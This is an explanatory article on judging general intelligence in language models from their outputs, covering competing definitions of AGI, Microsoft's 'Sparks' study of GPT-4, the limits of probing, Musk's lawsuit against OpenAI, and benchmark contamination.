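# Judging General Intelligence in Language Models from Their Outputs

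## The claim and the terms it uses

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, a number of researchers have argued from their outputs that these models have general intelligence, at least in an early form. They gave a model many different kinds of tasks, found the answers surprisingly good, and concluded that one broad ability produced them. Other researchers agree that the answers are good but reject the conclusion. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about words, because people use "general intelligence" in at least four senses and their claims that models have it vary widely in strength.

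### Language models, prompts and benchmarks

A language model takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. It starts as a network of adjustable numbers that makes no useful predictions. Developers train it on vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, by having it predict each next word and adjusting the numbers slightly to make the correct word more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it again on feedback. People or other programs rate its answers, or check whether its code runs and its arithmetic is correct, and the training makes the better kinds of answer more likely.

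There is disagreement about whether next-word prediction is as narrow a skill as it looks. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Agüera y Arcas thinks predicting words well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a system that masters language also gains a much wider capacity. Musser points out that language and other abilities are separable in humans, since people with brain damage can lose their speech and still do mathematics or play chess.

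A prompt is the text that a user gives the model, such as a question, an instruction, a document to summarise or a few worked examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Probing is a looser method in which a tester gives the model varied tasks to find out what it can do, and asks follow-up questions, including about answers that look suspicious. The result is a judgement that depends a good deal on the tester, unlike a benchmark score, which someone else can reproduce.

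### Three strengths of claim

The weakest claim is that a model shows signs of general intelligence, meaning that some of its answers are ones we would expect from a generally intelligent system but not from a narrow one. A model can show these signs without being generally intelligent, just as many people with a rash, which is a sign of measles, do not have measles. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Microsoft researchers who tested OpenAI's model GPT-4 in 2023, makes this claim in its title.

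A stronger claim is that the model *is* a general intelligence, though an early and incomplete one. The Microsoft researchers made this claim too, in the same paper, which is one reason readers confuse the two. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an October 2023 essay in Noema magazine by Agüera y Arcas and the Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig, defends it at length. The essay compares the models of that year with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now considered the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but unlike the earlier Differential Analyzer, it could run programs with loops and conditional instructions. On this view, a model that invents court cases and gets simple arithmetic wrong can still be general in the same way.

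The essay counts five kinds of generality: topics, tasks, modalities (text, images, sound), languages, and "instructability". The argument depends mostly on the last. Older systems performed one or more tasks that their engineers had planned for. A language model can take up a task from the prompt alone, given a few examples or just a description. The essay's example is a request for "equiantonyms", which it defines as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. Since a prompt can describe tasks that nobody planned for, the essay concludes that the models can competently do nearly any information task that humans can do, provided that one can pose and answer it in ordinary language and measure the performance.

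One weakness of the ENIAC comparison is that people can work out from ENIAC's instructions that the machine is general-purpose, but they can't yet work this out for a language model from the numbers inside it. The evidence that a model is general therefore has to come from its outputs, and what those outputs show is already in dispute.

The strongest of the three claims is that models have reached human-level general intelligence. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued for it in a comment in Nature in February 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made similar claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached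 AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He came close to giving a reason when he pointed to mathematical problems that had been open for a century and that models can now solve, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom in *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026). But at the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack cited by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

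Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post on X, quoted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. Around that sentence, he mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors used to train Astra, the four years from ChatGPT to Astra, and another 400,000 processors on their way. It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Days before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

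### Four definitions of general intelligence

Altman's complaint is only half right. The research literature contains some quite careful definitions. The trouble is that they disagree.

On the plainest definition, a system has general intelligence if it is competent across many different kinds of task (breadth) and its competence is more than superficial (depth). Researchers who test models mostly have this definition in mind. It doesn't specify how many kinds of task are required or how deep the competence must be. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig prefer "a multidimensional scorecard" to a yes-or-no verdict, although they also insist that there is a real gap between narrow and general systems. It is easy to shift from breadth to depth without noticing. Musser observes that many people now use "AGI" to mean something superhuman, whereas Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularize the term,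 calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 older definitions and proposed their own in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They made this exact. An agent acts, its environment returns observations and rewards, and the agent's success is the total reward that it can expect. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of its success in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

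Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

In the formula, π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one whose program is ten bits shorter than another's counts 1,024 times as much, and simple environments dominate the sum. No procedure can find K for every environment, so nobody can calculate the sum for a real system, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition only. In arguments about language models, it serves as an ideal and supports the view that performing well over a wide enough range is itself intelligence.

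François Chollet rejected that idea in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for what was built into the system (its priors), how much practice it has had (its experience), and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning needed. Under this definition, if two systems have the same priors and the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet argues that skill alone is little evidence of intelligence because it is "merely the output of the process of intelligence", and with unlimited practice developers can produce high skill at any number of tasks in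 a system that hardly generalises.

Legg and Hutter's definition has no such correction. An agent that learns slowly loses reward while it learns, but it isn't penalized for what it knew beforehand. The difference matters a great deal for language models because they have read so much. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. A defender can reply that a model learns "equiantonyms" from a single sentence, which is very efficient. Bach is measuring efficiency from the beginning of training, and the defender is measuring it from the beginning of the prompt. Chollet's text favours the earlier start, since he counts prior knowledge as well as practice.

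*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives the most recent of the four definitions, a grid that crosses levels of performance with generality. "General" here means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system is rated general at a given performance level only if it reaches that level on most of these tasks.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
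|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people working through a computer system, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
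| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | the protein-structure program AlphaFold | none |

Morris and colleagues rate the Noema essay's conception of AGI as "Emerging" on the grid. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter, highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, nearest to "Exceptional", three rows further down. If Brockman had the charter in mind, he was claiming far more by "AGI" than the Noema essay did. Morris and colleagues also object to the essay itself, arguing that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, has breadth without enough performance.

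### A pocket calculator and an average adult

A pocket calculator shows how the definitions differ. It does arithmetic better than any person and can do nothing else, so it has depth but no breadth. By Legg and Hutter's measure it scores close to zero, because it earns reward only in the rare environments that reward arithmetic. By Chollet's definition it has no intelligence, because its designers put in all its skill and it can't acquire more. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0 of their grid, the level for things that are not AI. This is a little odd, because the other levels depend on how well a system performs, and on performance alone a calculator would belong among the narrow superhuman systems.

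An average adult has breadth, and moderate depth in most everyday matters. This person does well by Legg and Hutter's measure, though far below the theoretical best, and also by Chollet's, since most adults can learn a new card game in an evening. The average adult is harder to place on the grid from Morris and colleagues, because its percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill in question, and the average adult doesn't know Portuguese, contract law or programming. If the tasks are mostly specialist skills, the average adult performs like an unskilled human on most of them and lands in the "Emerging" row, alongside the ChatGPT of 2023. If they are everyday tasks, nearly everyone is skilled, and the average adult sits around the 50th percentile, where "Competent" begins. Morris and colleagues leave the list of tasks to a future benchmark. Until that list is settled, "human-level"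 can mean the level of an ordinary person or the level of a professional in each field, and a model may well reach one level but not the other.

### How much a good answer proves

A good answer from a model is evidence for general intelligence only to the extent that the answer would be less likely if the model lacked it. The likelihood ratio measures this as how much more probable a result is under one explanation than under its rival.

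Suppose a pupil translates a sentence into French without a mistake, and either she knows French or she has memorised a phrasebook. If the sentence is in the phrasebook, the chance of a perfect translation might be 90 per cent on both explanations. The ratio of the two chances is then 1, and the translation does not help the teacher decide between them. If the sentence is not in the phrasebook, the chance might be 90 per cent for a pupil who knows French and 3 per cent for one who has only memorised the phrasebook, a ratio of 30. A teacher who first thought memorisation ten times likelier should multiply the 1:10 odds that the pupil knows French by 30, and should now think it three times likelier that she knows French.

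The same exam mark can therefore be strong evidence of a person's ability but weak evidence of a model's. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig grant this. When a human passes a well-made law exam, we assume competence on a range of related questions. Developers often tune a model narrowly to the kinds of question on the test, and such a model could pass without that wider competence. Testimony can be weak evidence for a similar reason. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that Huang's post also promotes Nvidia's processors. He had a commercial reason to announce AGI whether or not it had arrived, so his announcement should not much change anyone's estimate of whether it has.

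Likelihood ratios from several results can be multiplied only if the results are independent under each explanation being compared. For example, ten sentences from the same phrasebook are no better evidence that a speaker knows the language than one sentence is.

### The inference, step by step

Written out in full, the argument from a model's outputs to its general intelligence runs as follows.

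1. The tasks are varied. They come from unlike fields and call for unlike operations, so that one trick could not serve for all of them.
2. The answers are good, by a standard that the tester can state and defend.
3. The tasks were new to the model. If its training text contained them, or close copies of them (contamination), a good answer may be recall.
4. Success survives changes. The answers stay right when the tester alters a task's names and numbers, and they change when the tester alters its logic.
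5. The successes have a common source. One ability produces them, and not a large stock of separate ones.
6. That source is general intelligence.

Someone who claims only that a model shows signs of general intelligence doesn't need all six steps. Varied tasks and good answers are enough, as long as the likelihood ratio is above 1. The human-level claim needs more than the six steps, because none of them involves comparing the model with people.

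The choice of definition also affects which steps of the argument are difficult. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities and not the processes behind them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig likewise set no requirements for how a system works once it has passed a good test; if the test was not good enough, they say, one should improve it. On that view, the argument is nearly complete by the fourth step. For anyone who takes general intelligence to be an underlying ability, the fifth and sixth steps are the hard ones, because they move from performance (what a system does on an occasion) to competence (the ability that the occasion may reveal or hide). On Chollet's definition, even perfect answers could not settle whether a system is generally intelligent, since one would also have to know how much training and built-in knowledge it took to get them.

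## How the first study of GPT-4 was done

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* made the argument from a model's outputs to general intelligence famous. The researchers worked at Microsoft, which had invested more than a billion dollars in OpenAI and saw GPT-4 months before the public did. David Kestenbaum interviewed several of them for *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a 2023 episode of the radio programme This American Life, which tells how the work began. In September 2022, visitors demonstrated the model on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, near Seattle. It picked the right answer to a question from a school biology exam, as earlier models often could. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, was struck by the explanation that followed, which kept using the word "because" and gave a correct chain of reasons. He had been sure that such a program could only track correlations.

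A limited number of Microsoft staff then got access to GPT-4, after signing non-disclosure agreements. They couldn't discuss it with anyone else, so a small group met every Friday to compare what they had seen. Fourteen researchers, led by Sébastien Bubeck, wrote the paper. The 155-page paper came out in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released the model.

Some of the researchers had started as sceptics. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician, explained his doubts to Kestenbaum with a story about his wife, a psychologist. The couple met a professor who said he was working on isoperimetry on sections of the discrete hypercube. She replied that he was basically looking at the Johnson graph, a phrase she had picked up from her husband. She happened to be exactly right, and the professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan thought that language models did the same thing, and that a better model would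 only last a little longer before someone caught it out. This is a proper rival explanation because it predicts that the bluff should fail under enough questioning. Eldan spent days discussing mathematics with GPT-4, waiting for that to happen, and eventually gave up.

### Why the researchers did not rely on scores

In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview from the month the study was published, Bubeck explained why he distrusted benchmarks. OpenAI had not said what text it trained GPT-4 on, so that text might include the questions from any public benchmark. He had direct evidence for one large benchmark, BIG-Bench. Its makers had hidden an identifying code in the files, which a model should not know unless it had read them, and GPT-4 knew the code. Bubeck concluded that the model had seen the whole benchmark. Knowing the code doesn't quite prove that, but it is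 enough to make GPT-4's scores on BIG-Bench unreliable.

His other reasons would apply even to a model with uncontaminated training data. Tests designed for people leave out abilities that everyone has, such as remembering on Tuesday what they did on Monday, which GPT-4 could not do. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon questions it outscored every human user of the practice website. Bubeck warned against the headline that Amazon could now hire it, since interviewers don't test for that kind of memory. The benchmarks were also too easy for GPT-4. Much of what he wanted to test has no single right answer. If a benchmark scores a positive film review by comparing it with one that a person wrote, a better review may lose marks for being different.

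The team made up its own tasks. Bubeck wanted difficult, creative questions whose answers nobody could find by searching. He pointed out that a search engine can answer hard questions too, and nobody calls it intelligent. He looked for a system that could also explain, inspect and discuss its answers, so follow-up questions became part of the test.

A New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald describes the range of tasks. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a program that judges a person's risk of diabetes from age, sex, weight, height and blood tests. They also asked for a letter in the voice of Mahatma Gandhi to his wife, supporting an electron's candidacy for US president. Odd combinations like these are an easy way to create new tasks, but the parts may still be old. The proof about primes is in many textbooks, so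 a good result mostly shows that GPT-4 could put a known argument into verse.

The team also borrowed the false-belief test from psychology, which checks whether a child understands that someone else can believe something untrue. In the version Lee tried, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. After both come back, GPT-4 has to say what everyone thinks. It answered correctly that John thinks the cat is in the basket and Mark thinks it is in the box. It added that the cat thinks it is in the box, and that the box and the basket think nothing because they are not sentient. Lee told Kestenbaum that this answer gave him joy and made him lose sleep, though he still would not say that the model truly understood.

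The false-belief test fits badly with the search for new tasks because it is one of the best known tests in psychology. Eisenstein, in *A test of artificial intelligence*, a 2023 article for Nature, notes that the published literature documents such tests thoroughly, so a model's training data probably included descriptions of them. The remark about the box and the basket is less likely to come from a textbook, but the question used the word "everyone", and the remark may only reflect a literal reading of that word.

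### A unicorn in typesetting code

Bubeck had tried mathematical puzzles and poetry analysis, but he kept worrying that the answers might be somewhere on the internet. One night he woke up wondering whether GPT-4 could draw. The version he was testing handled only text, so he asked it to write code for a drawing in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use for their papers. He chose a unicorn because his young daughter loved unicorns.

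The model wrote some lines of TikZ code, and when Bubeck ran them, they drew a unicorn. It had an oval body, four rectangles for legs with little squares for hooves, a mane, an oval head, and a small yellow triangle for a horn. Nobody thought the drawing was good, but Bubeck was impressed by how abstract it was, because the model had assembled the parts that make something a unicorn. Earlier image-recognition programs could label photographs of cats and dogs, but a tiny change to the picture could flip the label, which researchers took as a sign that the programs had no real concept of a cat. Bubeck thought this program did have the concept of what it drew. He was also confident that nobody had ever posted a unicorn drawn in TikZ, and the drawing's value as evidence depends almost entirely on whether he was right.

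His colleague Ece Kamar did not believe it and assumed that the model had memorised a pink unicorn. To answer her, the team deleted the lines of code that drew the horn and turned the figure to face the other way. They then gave the code to a new session of GPT-4, explaining that it was for a unicorn and needed a horn. GPT-4 put the horn on the head, although it carried nothing over between sessions and so could not look back at its own drawing.

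This is better evidence than the first drawing, because a model that had only memorised a unicorn would probably produce the first drawing but fail the second test. The code for a drawing is a list of shapes and their coordinates. The model had to find the shape that served as the head, work out where its top was, and write coordinates for a triangle there. Because the figure now faced the other way, the horn's old coordinates would probably have put it near the tail. Eisenstein reports that Bubeck called the result "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems".

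The horn's placement is strong evidence against one rival explanation, that the model had memorised a picture, but much weaker evidence against others. A model that had read a lot of diagram code might have learned to attach small shapes to the top of the highest oval, which would put the horn in the right place without anything we would call a concept of a unicorn. The test's difficulty also depends on whether the edited code still contained comments labelling the parts of the drawing, which programmers often add. A label such as "head" would have shown the model where the horn belonged. Kamar recalled that the team could "strip down all of the code", which may mean that they removed any labels. If so, the test was hard. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing many animals with different parts missing, including some where the simple rule fails, such as a unicorn with its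 head lowered to graze.

Asking a model to draw a unicorn in TikZ would be a poor test today. Leading models now take in images as well as text, and so many people have written about Bubeck's unicorn that later models' training data very probably includes some of that writing. We should expect a 2026 model to draw a good unicorn, and we could learn little from the drawing about how the model produced it.

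### Nine eggs, a laptop and a nail

The other well-known probe was a puzzle meant to require an intuitive grasp of the physical world. The researchers listed a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and asked how to stack them stably. Bubeck read two answers aloud to Kestenbaum. ChatGPT, the older model, had proposed standing the bottle on a flat surface, balancing the nail on top, and putting the eggs on the nail. Bubeck said the model was just continuing the sentence.

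GPT-4 began with the book, laid flat on a table or the floor. It arranged the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square, with some space between them to spread the weight. The laptop went on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop, and the nail on the bottle cap, point up. The eggs are the clever part, because nine of them in a grid will hold up something flat, though they look like the worst thing in the list to build on. Nobody had given the model a table of sizes and shapes or a procedure for stacking things, and Kestenbaum felt that it must have formed some idea of what the words stood for.

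Bubeck said this was "absolutely the right answer". He mentions no attempt to build the stack, so he seems to have judged it by reading it. The plan is sensible, but some of the details are doubtful. According to the answer as Deccan Herald quotes it, the laptop "will fit snugly within the boundaries of the book and the eggs", although most laptops are bigger than most books. Eggs also tend to roll on a smooth cover. The laptop is supposed to lie with its screen facing down and its keyboard facing up, which is how a closed laptop lies, though a reader could mistake it for an error. One marker might give this answer nine out of ten and another six. A scoring rule written in advance would have settled what counted as right.

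The comparison with ChatGPT still shows that GPT-4 was better at this puzzle, since both models got the same question and the difference between their answers is obvious. Finding out whether GPT-4 was better at stacking in general would require testing both models with other objects. If the tester replaces the book with a pillow, a model that understands stability should move the laptop to the bottom. If there are five eggs, the square arrangement no longer works. A model that relied on a general habit of putting flat things low and pointed things high would solve the original puzzle but might well fail these variations.

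### Failures in planning and memory

The researchers were open about GPT-4's mistakes. In the Microsoft Research interview, Bubeck's favourite example is an arithmetic puzzle. The model is given a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and must change one digit so that the result changes in a specified way. The sum is 588. Suppose the target is 615. A person can notice that the total must rise by 27, and that changing 21 to 22 adds another 27. Someone who doesn't notice this can still try the digits one by one. According to Bubeck, GPT-4 did neither. It picked a digit more or less at random and wrongly claimed that changing it would work.

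Bubeck's explanation was that GPT-4 produced its answer one word at a time and couldn't think ahead. It had to work everything out in the text it was writing. When he asked it to print each step of a calculation, it did a little better, though it often skipped a step. Its errors also stayed in the text, so once it had named the wrong digit, the mistake became what he called "part of its truth", and it made further mistakes in justifying it. He called these very serious limitations, particularly for mathematics.

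GPT-4 also could not solve a Sudoku and was terrible at noughts and crosses. It could solve Olympiad-level maths problems and then make a mistake adding two numbers. It gave the researchers a completely confident but false answer that there was a McDonald's at gate C2 of Seattle's airport. It kept no memory between sessions, so a user who had taught it to work with new software had to explain it all again the next day.

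Bubeck thought GPT-4 fell short of full AGI because it lacked memory and learning. He did not think AGI also required coping with every possible environment, or doing so optimally, since people do neither. His standard therefore differs greatly from Legg and Hutter's. It also conflicts with the view of Chollet, who considers learning new skills central to intelligence, whereas Bubeck treated it as an important part that a later version might add.

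These are facts about a model of 2022 and 2023. Bubeck suspected even then that the trouble came from how GPT-4 generated its answers, and that a system would need something extra at the generation stage to plan and revisit its mistakes. From 2024 on, developers released models that write out long working before they answer, where they can try a digit, check it and try another if it fails. The digit puzzle is therefore not good evidence of a limit in current models. Bubeck also said that GPT-4 had not proved theorems that no human knows how to prove, and that doing so would be an unambiguous demonstration. By September 2026, Brockman was citing long-open mathematical problems that models had solved.

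### Probing as a method

Others had judged language models by trying things out on them before Microsoft's researchers did. In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that GPT-2, a much weaker model, was a step towards general intelligence, citing its unplanned abilities. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 2020 that its successor, GPT-3, showed hints of general intelligence. The Microsoft study took a similar approach on a far larger scale, with a better model and early access to it.

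The method's great advantage is that the tester can follow up a surprising result. When Kamar suspected that the model had memorised a picture, the team could devise a test to check this. A benchmark has fixed questions, so it would have shown only that the model drew a unicorn. Probing also suits a model whose abilities nobody can list in advance, since nobody can write a benchmark for drawing in TikZ until someone thinks that a text model might draw.

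It is hard to draw a general conclusion from a collection of such episodes, because the researchers had no rule for choosing tasks and no hypothesis fixed beforehand that a bad result would have refuted. Suppose a model succeeds at a quarter of unusual tasks. A team that tries 200 will collect about 50 successes, and a list of 50 successes looks much the same whether the model succeeds at a quarter of such tasks or nine tenths. The paper did report failures, which helps, but only a count of every attempt gives the success rate. Bubeck told the New York Times that GPT-4 could do many of the things he had expected it to fail at, "if not most of them". A sampling rule would have let the researchers estimate whether it was most.

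A language model usually picks each word with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one attempt and a poor one on the next. Bubeck reports one answer to the egg-stacking problem and doesn't say how often GPT-4 succeeded over repeated attempts.

No one marked the answers blind, that is, without knowing whether GPT-4, ChatGPT or a person had written them. Blind marking would have been useful even for something as plain as whether a head has a horn, because people judge talking machines generously. The model had also astonished the markers, one of them so much that he couldn't get back to sleep. Users of ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that used keyword rules to play a psychotherapist, talked to it as if it were human. Eisenstein quotes Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, on Turing's test of machine thought, in which a judge converses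 with a person or a machine and must tell which it is. She says that interacting with a program and getting impressions of it is "clearly not a robust way ...".

The same looseness can lead to the opposite conclusion. In August 2023, Konstantine Arkoudas, an AI researcher at the company Dyania Health, tested GPT-4 on 21 problems, found its performance inadequate and declared it "utterly incapable of reasoning". But 21 well-chosen failures cannot establish that a model never reasons, just as a few dozen well-chosen successes cannot establish that it does. The failures are good evidence for the more modest claim that GPT-4 does not reason reliably.

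Repeating the work would have made up for most of these weaknesses, but other researchers could not do it. The Microsoft team tested an early version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had tuned it to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. If an outsider got a worse drawing of a unicorn, a defender of the study could attribute it to the difference in versions. Mitchell told Eisenstein that the experiments were not reproducible and that it was unclear which version the team had used or how OpenAI had trained it. The public model also changed over time, and some researchers found that its performance differed considerably from what earlier papers had described.

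### Marcus's criticism and the exploratory defence

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, attacked the paper almost at once in a post that Communications of the ACM also carried. He called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and asked whether a calculator, ELIZA or Siri might also count as an early yet incomplete version of AGI. He argued that nobody could seriously test the claim that the model had general intelligence, because neither company had disclosed the model's design or its training text. He also passed on a worry from the computer scientist Ernie Davis that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training text, so a new test question might stop being new soon after a researcher typed it in.

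Marcus was right that the paper set no lower limit on what counts as "early yet incomplete", though the calculator is a weak example because GPT-4 plainly had some breadth. His point about the training text is stronger, but he overstates it. Without the text, no one can look up whether a task was new, but testers can still alter a task until a memorised answer would be wrong, as the team did when it turned the unicorn round. For outsiders to do this, they need a stable model that they can query and that is not trained on their questions, and they had no such model in March 2023.

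The defence of the study is that it was openly exploratory. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks the paper was publicity in the form of research, complained that the authors "literally acknowledge" in their introduction that their approach is subjective and informal and may not meet the standards of rigorous evaluation. One can also read that admission as candour. Bubeck and Lee told the New York Times that they had been unsure how to describe what they saw, and chose the word "sparks" in the hope of catching other researchers' imagination. In the Microsoft Research interview, Bubeck said that studying a big model directly is like trying to understand the phases of water by staring at a waterfall, and that the field needed small controlled experiments. He thought it a reasonable hypothesis that GPT-4 had become intelligent in order to make sense of its training data, but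 said that checking this might take decades.

This defence is enough for the weak claim in the paper's title, because informal work can find signs of general intelligence. It is not enough for the claim that GPT-4 was an early form of AGI, or for Bubeck's claim of undeniable evidence, because exploratory work suggests hypotheses for later work to test. This American Life reports that several researchers who had read the paper made a similar point to Kestenbaum, saying that to prove something is intelligent, one would want all kinds of experiments that nobody had yet done.

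### The paper as evidence in court

At the end of February 2024 Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in San Francisco. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) accused them of breaking an agreement to develop AGI as a non-profit, for the benefit of humanity. According to the extract in Reason's *Battle of the Tech Titans, Musk v. Altman*, Microsoft's licence from OpenAI covered only technology short of AGI, so Microsoft had no right to GPT-4 if the model was AGI. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged breach of contract* (2024) reports that Musk asked the court to determine whether GPT-4 might qualify as AGI.

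The complaint quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. But the complaint itself made a much stronger claim, "on information and belief", that GPT-4 "is an AGI algorithm". Lawyers use "on information and belief" for something that the plaintiff believes but does not know at first hand. The complaint's claim omits "early", "incomplete" and "could reasonably be viewed as", the qualifiers that made the researchers' sentence defensible.

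The complaint also cited exam results from OpenAI's technical report, including scores in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam and the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* objects that good marks in structured exams do not by themselves indicate AGI, and that GPT-4 did badly in other exams. GPT-4 therefore fell short of the definition in OpenAI's charter. The paper could not have settled the contractual question, because the licence left it to OpenAI's board to decide when the company had reached AGI.

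OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in March 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Musk's dispute with the company went to trial in federal court in Oakland. In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the filing deadline and did not rule on the allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

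## Whether the tasks were new to the model

The Microsoft researchers invented their own tasks because they could not see GPT-4's training text, but Kamar still suspected that the model had memorised its drawing of a unicorn. Any impressive answer may likewise have been in the training text, or been adapted from something similar there. Until a tester has shown that this is unlikely, a success is weak evidence of general ability.

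### Copies, paraphrases, templates and cramming

GSM8k is a public benchmark of primary-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (624). The training text may contain an exact copy of this problem with its answer. It may contain a paraphrase with the same answer, in which Ana sends three-page letters to two cousins. Or it may contain neither, but include hundreds of problems built on the same template, in which somebody does something a certain number of times a week and the reader calculates the total for a year.

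A developer can also deliberately train a model on questions similar to a benchmark's. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) call this "cramming for the leaderboard" and point out that a strong model can generate many such questions from a few real ones. They suspected cramming in models such as Falcon-180B-Chat and Tigerbot-70B-Chat, which ranked above Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard but did worse on a new writing test.

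If a model reproduces 624 from memory, its answer is no evidence that it can do arithmetic. A model that has learned the template has a real skill, roughly the one schools try to teach, but it is narrow and would not help with stacking eggs and a laptop. So whether a task is new is a matter of degree, and how new it needs to be depends on the claim. A familiar template is enough to show that a model can do word problems of one kind, but not that it has an ability that would carry over to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

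### What a new task is worth

Some invented figures illustrate how much it matters whether a task is new. Suppose a tester thinks a model is four times as likely to handle a certain kind of task by recall as by a general method. The odds of a general method are then 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. A general method would give the right answer with probability 0.9. If similar tasks are common on the web, recall might do so with probability 0.6. A right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.5 to 4 and the probability of a general method to about 27 per cent.

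If the task is new, recall might succeed only by luck, with probability 0.05. The ratio is now 0.9/0.05, or 18, which raises the odds to 18 to 4 and the probability to about 82 per cent, even though the answer may be identical in both cases.

Ten right answers are no stronger evidence of general intelligence than one if recall explains them just as well. Where recall would also succeed with probability 0.9, each answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. Ten of these multiply to 1, so the tester's estimate stays at 20 per cent.

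Even where recall is somewhat less successful, multiplying the ratios can mislead, because it assumes that recall succeeds or fails separately on each question. Ten answers with a ratio of 1.5 each would then give a combined ratio of about 58 and a probability of 94 per cent. But the questions in a benchmark usually sit together in one file. If 0.6 is really the chance that the model trained on that file, recall produces either all ten answers or none, and the chance of ten right answers by recall is still 0.6. The chance by a general method is at most 0.9. The combined ratio therefore can't exceed 1.5, so a perfect score on the whole file would be weaker evidence than a single success on a new question. The tester should not raise the probability above 27 per cent.

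### Searching the training text

Nobody knows the real probabilities, so researchers look for direct signs that a model has seen a test. The most obvious method is to search the training text for pieces of the test. OpenAI checked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Outsiders usually can't run this search because most developers keep their training text secret.

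Olmo 3 is an exception because its developers published its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of it. They found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the developers had reported scores. The developers have since fixed the mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues then looked for paraphrases, using one program to find passages close in meaning and a language model to judge whether they matched. They found at least one paraphrase for 76 per cent of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces, and for every task in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises. The best of the standard filters would have removed only 6.5 per cent of the confirmed matches.

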